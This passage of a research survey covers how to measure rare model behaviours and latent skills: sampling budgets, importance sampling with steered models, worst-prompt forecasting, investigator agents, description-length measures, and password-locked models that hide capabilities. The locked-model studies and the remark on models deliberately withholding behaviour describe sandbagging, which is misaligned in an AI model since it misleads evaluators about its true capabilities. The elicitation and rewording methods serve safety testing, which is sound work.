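|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one response each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe. After 10,000 they were ten percentage points apart.

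### Successes that aren't real

More attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely. Someone who guesses blindly on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser has a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. At large k, pass@k may therefore partly measure how few answers are possible.

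Qu's remedy, taken from Yue and others, is to check the reasoning in a random sample of the correct attempts and report what share are false successes. If a model succeeds in 20 of 10,000 attempts and 15 of those successes were guesses, its real rate is 0.05% rather than 0.2%.

Grading errors cause the same problem. The table above relies on an automated judge. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one response to about 63% of the requests, even for a perfectly safe model. The true error rate may be much lower, though Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Counting the requests with at least one flagged response in 10,000 is especially vulnerable to these mistakes, because one false flag is enough to count a request. An estimated rate for a single request is more trustworthy, provided it is well above the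 judge's error rate.

### Scoring a chosen response

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a given response without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes one pass through the model and works even for probabilities like 10⁻³⁰, which are too small to measure by sampling in practice.

But a behaviour's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that show it, so the probability of one response is only a lower bound, and often a very loose one. If a model could give the same advice in 10,000 equally likely wordings, scoring one wording would understate the behaviour's probability by a factor of 10,000. Comparing models by their scores on one response can also mislead. Fine-tuning a model to begin every answer with "Certainly!" would make a target sentence without that opening far less likely,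 even if the model gave the same advice as often as before.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured in three ways how likely models were to explain how to make dangerous substances. The first was the probability of one specific sentence, which took little compute but was too narrow. The second was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it applies only once the model has started to comply. Supplying part of a solution to see whether the model completes it is a similar test for reasoning. The third was to sample responses and count those that contained the key word. This came closest to the likelihood they wanted to measure, but took the most compute.

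### Estimating rates too low to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating the probability of an output too rare to turn up in a sample. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and the behaviour was always a single token. The models always chose their most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input, which was random text of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words. To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of text. They then tested the methods on 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

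Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. This draws inputs from a second distribution, Q, in which the behaviour is common, then corrects for having done so:

P(B) = average over samples x from Q of P(x)/Q(x) if x shows the behaviour, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the true rate is one in a million and Q raises it to one in two. A typical success is then 500,000 times more likely under Q than under the original distribution P, so it counts as 0.000002 of a success. Half the samples are successes, so the average is the true rate, 0.000001. A thousand samples from Q can be enough for a good estimate, while sampling from P would take many millions.

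Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour. The better of their two versions records the model's internal state just before it scores the tokens, for many ordinary inputs. It splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across inputs, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. 65,536 states yield about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

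Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it can work only if somebody can find examples of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a hypothetical model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that led to a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

Later work on the same models and data makes the ranking look less certain. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu used a measure that stays finite and added a method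 that approaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages has a 10% chance of leading to the next, the rare event has a one in a billion chance, but each 10% is easy to measure.

The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer one. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, which may be the right choice for a safety test. But predicting single tokens in tiny models is very different from predicting the behaviours that safety researchers worry about.

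Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole responses from the five chat models in the table. They fixed the prompt and sampled from an unsafe version of each model, made by activation steering, which here meant adding a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. If the steering is too strong, the unsafe version produces text the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore blended the two versions or used the unsafe one for only the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the least error. With 1,000 samples, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 samples drawn directly from the original models.

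They ran a similar test on two models for two other faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

Some of their estimates are as low as 10⁻¹², which are hard to check because 10,000 plain samples give almost no information about rates below about one in 10,000. The method could also miss a behaviour without any warning. If the original model usually complies in one style and the steered version in another, hardly any samples will be in the original's style, and the estimate will probably be too low. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Angell et al., 2026) describes an alternative that needs no steered version. This method takes a random walk through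 possible responses, favouring those a judge scores highly, but the paper's experiments so far concern the readability of children's stories from a small model.

### From one prompt to many

A precise rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 gave a harmful response an estimated one time in about a million. When asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", it did so 19% of the time. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so it isn't typical, but 10,000 responses to the original question would almost certainly have included nothing harmful.

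Nobody can test every prompt, so Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how likely the worst one would be to produce the behaviour. They estimated this probability for each test prompt and kept the ten highest estimates. Their forecast assumes that as the number of prompts grows, the logarithm of the highest probability approaches zero following a power law.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and ten times as many prompts should shrink it by a third again, to 10⁻²·⁷ or about 0.2%. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 1.7%. This extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel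 distribution.

They tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each, using two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest probabilities.

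Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one specific sentence, which is a problematic measure. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses instead, and in three-quarters of cases they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues later replaced the single-sentence probability with their importance-sampling estimates. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst rates among the other 70% at several thresholds.

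Both groups assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary use that stays much the same from month to month, but it fails when users change their prompts in response to what the model does.

### Training a model to find the prompt

Another approach is to search for a prompt that brings out a given behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to do this. They gave ordinary prompts to a target model, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. Next, the investigator proposed several prompts for each response, and training favoured those that made the target model most likely to give that response. Later rounds penalised strategies the investigator had already found.

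In one experiment, Li and colleagues had the base model Llama-3.1 8B continue 4,096 web passages of 64 tokens each, then asked the investigator for a prompt that would produce each continuation. At least one working prompt was known to exist in every case, namely the original passage. The investigator found more effective prompts after the second stage of training than after the first, but many of them simply said "repeat after me" and gave the target text. Such prompts show that the model can copy, but reveal very little about its prior. The penalties pushed the investigator towards more informative prompts, such as a topic heading or opening phrase that led naturally to the target.

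Li and colleagues also searched the chat version of the model for behaviours described in words. With 25 attempts at each, the investigator elicited 85% of 3,600 common misconceptions and 81% of 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. An investigator with only the first stage of training elicited 82% and 76%, so most of the success came from that stage, which is the simplest part of the method.

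These figures show that prompts can elicit the behaviour, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter it. They may also count some responses that aren't faults. For example, one target was the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The successful prompt was a first-person account of being bitten and starting to change, and the model continued the story, which looks more like role-play than a mistaken belief.

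An investigator trained with RL again faces the sparse-reward problem if the target rarely shows the behaviour. Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound, which a summary of its work on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses fit a written description. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that the method samples from a separate proposal model, which gives the investigator a smoother reward. The method resembles importance sampling, but its aim is to learn which prompts are getting closer to eliciting the behaviour.

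By July 2026, automated search was finding many odd behaviours. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) publicly catalogues more than 1,300 behavioural patterns in leading open-weight models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. A catalogue like this can't show how many patterns the search missed. Researchers can get some idea by planting behaviours in models and seeing whether an investigator finds them, as *AuditBench* (2026) does. Its investigator can use tools that an ordinary chat doesn't offer, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply or having the model speak as the user.

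### Telling a model to ignore its prior

Sometimes a model has the information it needs to answer correctly but gives a more familiar answer instead. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*, using the eight-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. In one example, the model had to decode a word by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l correctly, then answered "infield".

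The same thing happened when the model counted repeated letters. It was often right when the answer was a multiple of ten, but never right for most other numbers. Zhang and colleagues tried adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for the cipher. For comparison, they fine-tuned one layer of the model and tested it only on answers that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

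| Task | Original prompt | With the instruction | After fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Forming acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Decoding a shifted word | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |

The instruction contains nothing about how to count, so the improvement is good evidence that the model could already do much of the task. Avoiding round numbers alone wouldn't explain it, since a random guess among the other numbers up to 100 would be right only about 1% of the time. On the cipher task, however, a tester who tried only the instruction would have concluded that the model couldn't do much better than 35%, when light fine-tuning took it to 99%. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model something, since it improved performance on two tasks where the prior should matter little, though by much less.

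Prompts work less well when the task depends on judgement. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) examined how models label text from social media, games, news and forums as toxic or not. Adding information to the prompt corrected only 36.4% of the models' initial errors, and errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. Models did better when their existing concept of toxicity was closer to the definition they were given. Memorising the test texts didn't seem to help.

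When the researchers gave the models a definition that didn't match the task, the models followed it and were just as confident as before, so they weren't simply ignoring their instructions. A definition can apparently change how a model labels text without making it agree with the people who wrote the correct labels. Some of the persistent errors may also be reasonable disagreements, since people often differ about what is toxic. The 36.4% is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed prior than a similar result on a counting task would be.

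### What a failed test means

If a model never shows a behaviour in testing, that result is specific to the prompt, decoding method and sampling budget used. Changing the prompt can raise a behaviour's rate from one in a million to one in five, as it did for Phi-4. Truncation rules such as top-p sampling can make a response impossible to sample.

The result of a test also depends on the number of samples. A behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 will probably not appear in 1,000 samples, but it will appear about 100 times in an RL run that draws ten million. Qu therefore defines a model's "effective" support by whether successes are common enough to find with a feasible amount of sampling. By that definition, the same base model can fail a small test and still produce many successes for a large training run to reinforce. All of these tests also assume that the model isn't deliberately withholding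 the behaviour.

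## Testing a prior by how little training brings a behaviour out

Sampling can miss a skill that a model would show after very little training. A second family of tests therefore measures how much information training must supply before the model shows the skill. If a small amount is enough, the training probably elicited a skill the model already had, but if a large amount is needed, the training probably taught the model something new.

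This inference rests on a counting argument. An update that fits in b bits can turn a given model into at most 2^b different models, so a small update can select a skill but not describe one. For example, 208 bits (26 bytes) can hold about 26 letters of text, which is enough to tell a good student to "show your working" but not nearly enough to teach arithmetic to someone who has never learned it.

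### Counting parameters

In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how few of a model's parameters, or weights, a developer has to train to bring out a capability. The researchers trained only randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning. If a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a partly trained version that scores 60% has recovered half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across several task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the results don't depend on finding a few special weights that control the skill.

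Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with fewer resources, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so the new matrix is W + AB. The smallest ordinary LoRA for a model with eight billion weights still trains about three million numbers. Their version, TinyLoRA, adjusts each matrix along fixed random combinations of its main directions. It trains only the size of each adjustment, and many layers can share the same few numbers.

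They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics word problems, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

| Parameters trained | Score after RL | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Across the whole study, SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT makes the model learn everything in a written solution, including details such as wording and layout that have nothing to do with being right. In RL, only the rewards carry useful information. Four answers to each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times, give 90,000 rewards worth at most one bit each, and the 13 parameters can store at most 208 bits of that. Another possible reason is that the SFT solutions weren't the model's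 own, and it might need a smaller update to imitate its own correct answers.

A tester who used only SFT would have greatly overestimated how much information the model needed. A parameter count is therefore an upper bound on that information, and a better training method might lower it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain on GSM8K came from better mathematics. Elsewhere in the paper, with a different set-up, the same model scores 88.2% before training rather than 76%, and training 13 parameters raises its score only to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain in the table may therefore come from the format of the prompt or the answer. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

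The harder problems are more informative. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap, and training 196 closed 87%. But a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics closed only 29% of its gap with 196 parameters, and Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. One possible explanation is that Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems, in which case some of the "latent skill" would be familiarity with the test.

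### Counting bits

Parameters are a crude unit, because a parameter can hold many bits or almost none. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information directly. Their measure uses the loss on each example, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and 93% gives about 0.1. For n training examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

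EDL = (sum of the n losses on the first pass through the data) − n × (final test loss)

Each term in the sum is the model's loss on an example just before it trains on that example. The final test loss is the model's average loss on new examples after all training, which may take many passes over the data.

The formula comes from a thought experiment in which Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Bob has the same starting model, the same training procedure and all the questions, but not the answers. Alice could send billions of weights, but she can use fewer bits by sending the answers one at a time, compressed using the model's predictions. The less the model expects an answer, the more bits it takes to send. After each answer, Alice and Bob both train their copies of the starting model on it, so the copies stay identical and later answers take fewer bits.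 The total number of bits sent is the first term in the formula.

Some of that amount would remain even with the finished model, because it can't predict every answer. The second term subtracts this remainder, leaving the information that the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 examples and the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.1. The loss could stay at 1 bit for five examples and then drop all at once, or it could fall steadily over the whole set.

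| | Drop after 5 examples | Steady fall over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of first-pass losses | 104.5 bits | about 550 bits |
| 1,000 × final test loss | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| EDL | 4.5 bits | about 450 bits |

The two models start and finish with the same loss, so testing them only before and after training wouldn't distinguish them. The first could probably already do the task and needed training only to identify which task was required, while the second had to learn something from most of the examples.

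EDL also depends on the training procedure, as Donoway and colleagues stress. If the learning rate is so low that the loss hardly moves during the first pass, and later passes bring the loss down to 0.1, EDL is close to 900 bits even for a skill that five examples could have unlocked at a higher rate. Comparisons between models are fair only if the tester uses the same procedure for each model or tunes it equally well for each. The definition covers only supervised fine-tuning, so we can't yet calculate EDL for RL.

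### What a low or high figure can mean

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show how EDL behaves. In one, the answers are coin flips. Sending 1,000 of them takes 1,000 bits, and the final model still needs 1 bit for each new one, so EDL is zero. Memorising all 1,000 wouldn't lower the model's test loss. EDL therefore measures only what generalises, however long the training runs.

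One example can sometimes supply many bits. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible rules, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer then identifies the rule and provides log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of information. Elicitation might work like this, with one example indicating which of the model's existing skills to use.

Donoway and colleagues go too far when they extend this to yes-or-no answers. They argue that such an answer can share far more information with the rule than its own entropy (its average information content), which is mathematically impossible. A single "yes" can provide 10 bits if only one of the 1,024 rules predicts it, but that "yes" is then so rare that the average answer provides only about 0.01 bits.

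A low EDL doesn't always mean that a skill was latent, because a rarely needed skill hardly affects the average loss. If a model learns a rule from scratch but the rule applies to only 1% of test questions, the EDL over the whole test set will be small. This could easily happen with a dangerous skill that few questions call for, so a tester should measure EDL on questions that need the skill.

Answer formats can also mislead. If every training answer begins with "The answer is", the model learns this phrase within a few examples and its loss drops sharply. The curve then looks like elicitation even if the model can't do the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the response that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand. Neither remedy fully solves the problem for long reasoning, because writing out more steps is partly a matter of format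 and partly what makes the solution work.

Their most useful case is a task that needs many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose there are 100 pieces, each question needs one at random, and a single example teaches one piece. The loss is 1 bit when the piece is unknown and 0.1 bits when it is known. EDL per example then changes differently than it did in the earlier case, where the loss dropped after five examples.

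| Training examples | EDL per example, skill unlocked after 5 | EDL per example, 100 pieces to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 100 | 0.045 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 180 | 0.025 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 bits | 0.09 bits |

With only ten examples, the model that has to learn 100 pieces still fails on most new questions, so it has absorbed little that generalises. With more examples it learns more of the pieces, and the figure rises until most of them are familiar. After that, new examples mostly repeat old ones. Donoway and colleagues treat this rise as a sign of teaching, and a fall from the beginning as a sign of elicitation.

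### EDL in real models

Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

The researchers' strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, then measured how much information it needed for a related target task. The earlier lesson cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the result from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Because they had taught the skill themselves, they knew the model had it, whereas in most comparisons of elicitation and teaching, researchers have to guess which skills a model already has.

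*Bits That Count*, presented at a 2026 conference, extended the work to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large share of a model's best performance. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching. EDL also predicted when LoRA would do worse than full fine-tuning.

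According to Donoway and colleagues, a small adapter begins to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when it elicits a skill, and at more than 1 bit when it teaches one. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits of random data per parameter. An adapter that is teaching a skill may therefore fall behind because it is running short of space, but this is unlikely for one that is eliciting a skill, which falls behind at 40 to 400 times less than this capacity. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question.

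Lower loss doesn't always mean better performance, which is a problem for any measure based on loss. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the reasoning performance. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out examples fell. EDL would probably have been positive for these smaller models too, since they got better at predicting the text of solutions. The large model's gain is good evidence of elicitation, because 29 examples are too few to teach reasoning from scratch, but showing this requires a test of problem-solving as well as a loss curve.

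### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

One way to check an elicitation method is to try it on a model with a known hidden skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full performance without using the password.

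A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to fully restore a hidden skill. Training on one skill also tended to unlock others, even some with a different password. This is especially good evidence of elicitation, since demonstrations of one skill contain little information about how to perform another. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, RL still often worked. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. That could matter a great deal if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who would have to write the demonstrations.

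These locks may have been unusually easy to break. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made tougher ones using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activations behind a behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from models with either kind of lock, but activation steering didn't. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the tougher locks. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible and found signs that combining methods works better than using one.

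It is hard to say how far these experiments apply to skills that nobody hid. The researchers used fine-tuning to hide the skills, so it isn't surprising that more fine-tuning could reveal them. A skill that pre-training left half-formed might need much more fine-tuning. Testing a method on models with hidden skills also shows only whether it can find a skill that is present. To learn whether a method wrongly reports a skill as latent, researchers need models that lack the skill, such as those in the multiplication experiment before they were taught to multiply.

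### Why fine-tuning can leave old skills in place

Locked skills may be easy to recover because fine-tuning often changes how a model uses a skill without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), using small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. They built some with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

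In one task, Jain and colleagues took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. In some of the new data, the second letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the first. If the difference was 3, the model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding 3. They call such an addition to an existing skill a "wrapper". The model still uses the old skill, and it fails on strings where the difference isn't 3.

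Jain and colleagues tested in several ways whether fine-tuning had only added a "wrapper" over a model's old skills. Removing a few weights or neurons often made a model return to its old task, and a simple linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations could still recover the old answers. They also tried "reverse fine-tuning", or training the model again on some of its original data. The old skill often came back within a few steps, which means the first round of fine-tuning can't have erased it in those cases. This also happened in language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple stories. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training in the same way while fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose.

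However, they studied fine-tuning with learning rates that were often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pre-training. Such gentle training is the most likely to leave old skills intact, so their finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's capabilities may not hold for heavier training. Quick recovery of a skill also shows only that something useful remains, since a model might relearn the skill quickly from fragments without having kept all of it.

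### A sharp divide or a scale

Donoway and colleagues describe elicitation and teaching as qualitatively different, but their example with 100 pieces of knowledge suggests a scale with no marked point at which teaching becomes elicitation. A model that knows none of the pieces absorbs about 90 bits in learning them all. A model that already knows half absorbs about 45 bits, and one that knows 90 of the pieces absorbs about 9 bits.

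The shape of the curve doesn't clearly separate elicitation from teaching either. For the model missing only ten pieces, EDL per example is a tenth as large at every point, but it still rises until about 180 examples and then falls. The model's total EDL looks close to elicitation, but its curve looks like teaching. Even the skill that five examples unlocked would show a rise if the tester tried sets of one to five examples. Elicitation and teaching are the ends of a range, and many real skills probably lie between them.

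In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such intermediate cases. They define a model's "reachability" as how far and how readily it can improve with a given training procedure, information and budget. They took saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 from different stages of its training and compared two kinds of RL on them, one that rewarded correct answers and one that gave rewards at random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any gain under them must come from what the model already has, together with cues in the prompt.

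| Version of OLMo-2 | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early mid-training (5 billion tokens later) | not given here | 26.8 points |

On artificial school arithmetic problems, a version of the model from early pre-training barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of pre-training solved only 2.5% of problems at first, then gained an average of 79.5 percentage points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. A version from soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage of text prediction on selected data, began at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards alone. The version from the end of pre-training seems to have had enough relevant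 skill to improve greatly once rewards showed which answers were right, but not enough to improve much from random rewards.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no mathematics to learn from. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The improvement must have drawn on skill the model already had, though they accept that the model may only have learned to produce its correct answers more reliably.

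Random rewards are an erratic test, however. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. The average gains are more trustworthy than the best runs, because picking out the best run requires knowing the right answers, which brings back a little of the information that the random rewards were meant to exclude.

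Two versions of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of the problems before training with correct rewards, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. They may have differed in how often they found correct answers over many samples, which a single score wouldn't show. Either way, what a model can reach depends on the training method, the information supplied and the budget. A developer worried about misuse would learn more from estimating how many examples and how much computing an attacker would need than from deciding whether to call the result elicitation or teaching.

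## Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reasoning

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 get much of their skill from RL on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. This training raises scores, but since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it find the same solutions more often.

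### Base models catch up over many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k. For mathematics they used Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They compared each model with a version trained with RL on school and competition problems and rewarded only for correct answers.

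The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six sets of problems. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers without worked examples in the prompt, but they were given none here. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in programming and in problems that included pictures.

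RL can produce a crossing like this just by raising the success rate on some problems and lowering it on others. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 1%. RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 3%. But the trained model can never average above 50%, however many attempts it gets, while the base model reaches 96% with 256 attempts. The two curves cross at about 28 attempts.

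Yue and colleagues found signs of this trade-off. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems the model solved at a high rate and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could solve.

They also used perplexity to test whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns a text high probability. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test covered two problems and an average over tokens can hide one unlikely but decisive step. In a solution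 of 1,000 tokens, a single decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

### Sound solutions or lucky guesses

A common objection is that guessing also succeeds when k, the number of attempts, is large enough. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts, but reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024. That reply isn't enough for AIME problems, because blind guessing often succeeds within 1,000 attempts.

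They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 and did so for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 such problems, after they set aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model did so for 4 of 6.

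These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, but six AIME problems is a very small sample. Guessing could also favour the base model, because its answers vary more and its guesses therefore cover more of the possible numbers, whereas a trained model may give the same wrong answer every time. The programming results avoid this problem, since a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess. However, they address a slightly different question, because the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation.

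The trained model's loss of variety partly explains why the base model's pass@k overtakes it as k grows. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample more randomly, to match the base model's variety, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Yue and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the claim that the base model limits post-training in general. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored above the base model at every number of attempts they tested. RL also did not make full use of the base model's abilities. Across six RL algorithms, the trained model's score on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256. They limit their conclusion to current RL methods and leave open whether much more training would change it.

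### Twenty-nine problems that RL fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after RL. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts per problem | Share of the 29 problems solved by the original model |
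|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 100% |

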